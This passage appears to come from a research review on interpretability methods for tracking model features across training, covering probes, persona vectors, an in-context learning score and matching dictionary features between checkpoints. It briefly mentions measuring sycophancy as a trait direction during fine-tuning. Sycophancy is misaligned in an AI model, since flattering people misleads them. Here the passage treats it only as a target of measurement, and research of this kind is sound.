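This criticism applies only partly to researchers who use the final model's features, because they do study how the model changes during training. But they can't forecast a run with features that are available only after it ends. Using those features to predict another run is also difficult, because Dingeto's probes detected nothing in models trained from other seeds before realignment. Researchers could align each checkpoint of the second run with the first run's finished model during training, but it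 is an open question whether this would give any advance warning.

Researchers can also fix the feature before the training they want to study. Barez and colleagues describe persona vectors, directions that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy. Researchers can find a direction from a written description of the trait, then measure how far a model moves along it during fine-tuning. This movement correlates strongly with changes in the model's behaviour. The method avoids choosing the feature with hindsight, but the measurement can still be wrong if fine-tuning changes which direction corresponds to the trait.

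You can also measure a capability through inputs and outputs, without using hidden directions. Barez and colleagues give the example of the in-context learning score, which is the prediction loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th. A more negative score means the model benefits more from the extra context. Because the score has the same meaning at every checkpoint, it can show when the ability appears. In one set of models, it changed abruptly while induction heads were forming, but linking the two still required looking inside the model.

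The best argument for fixed features is that they make checkpoints comparable. Du and colleagues point out that feature numbering is arbitrary in separately trained dictionaries, so feature 100 in one has no connection to feature 100 in another. Matching features across dictionaries afterwards can create an apparent change or hide a real one. When the features are fixed, any difference between two checkpoints' measurements must come from the model.

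That difference measures a change in the feature's strength only if the direction means the same thing at both checkpoints. You can test this by checking that the dictionary reconstructs both checkpoints' activations about equally well, that the feature is active on similar text, and that adding or removing the direction has a similar effect. If the reading still drops, realignment or a new probe can show whether the content has only moved to another direction. These conditions are easiest to meet over a short stretch of fine-tuning, where the model is already fully trained, and hardest over a whole pretraining run, which begins with random weights. SAE-Track found that most directions move substantially during pretraining.
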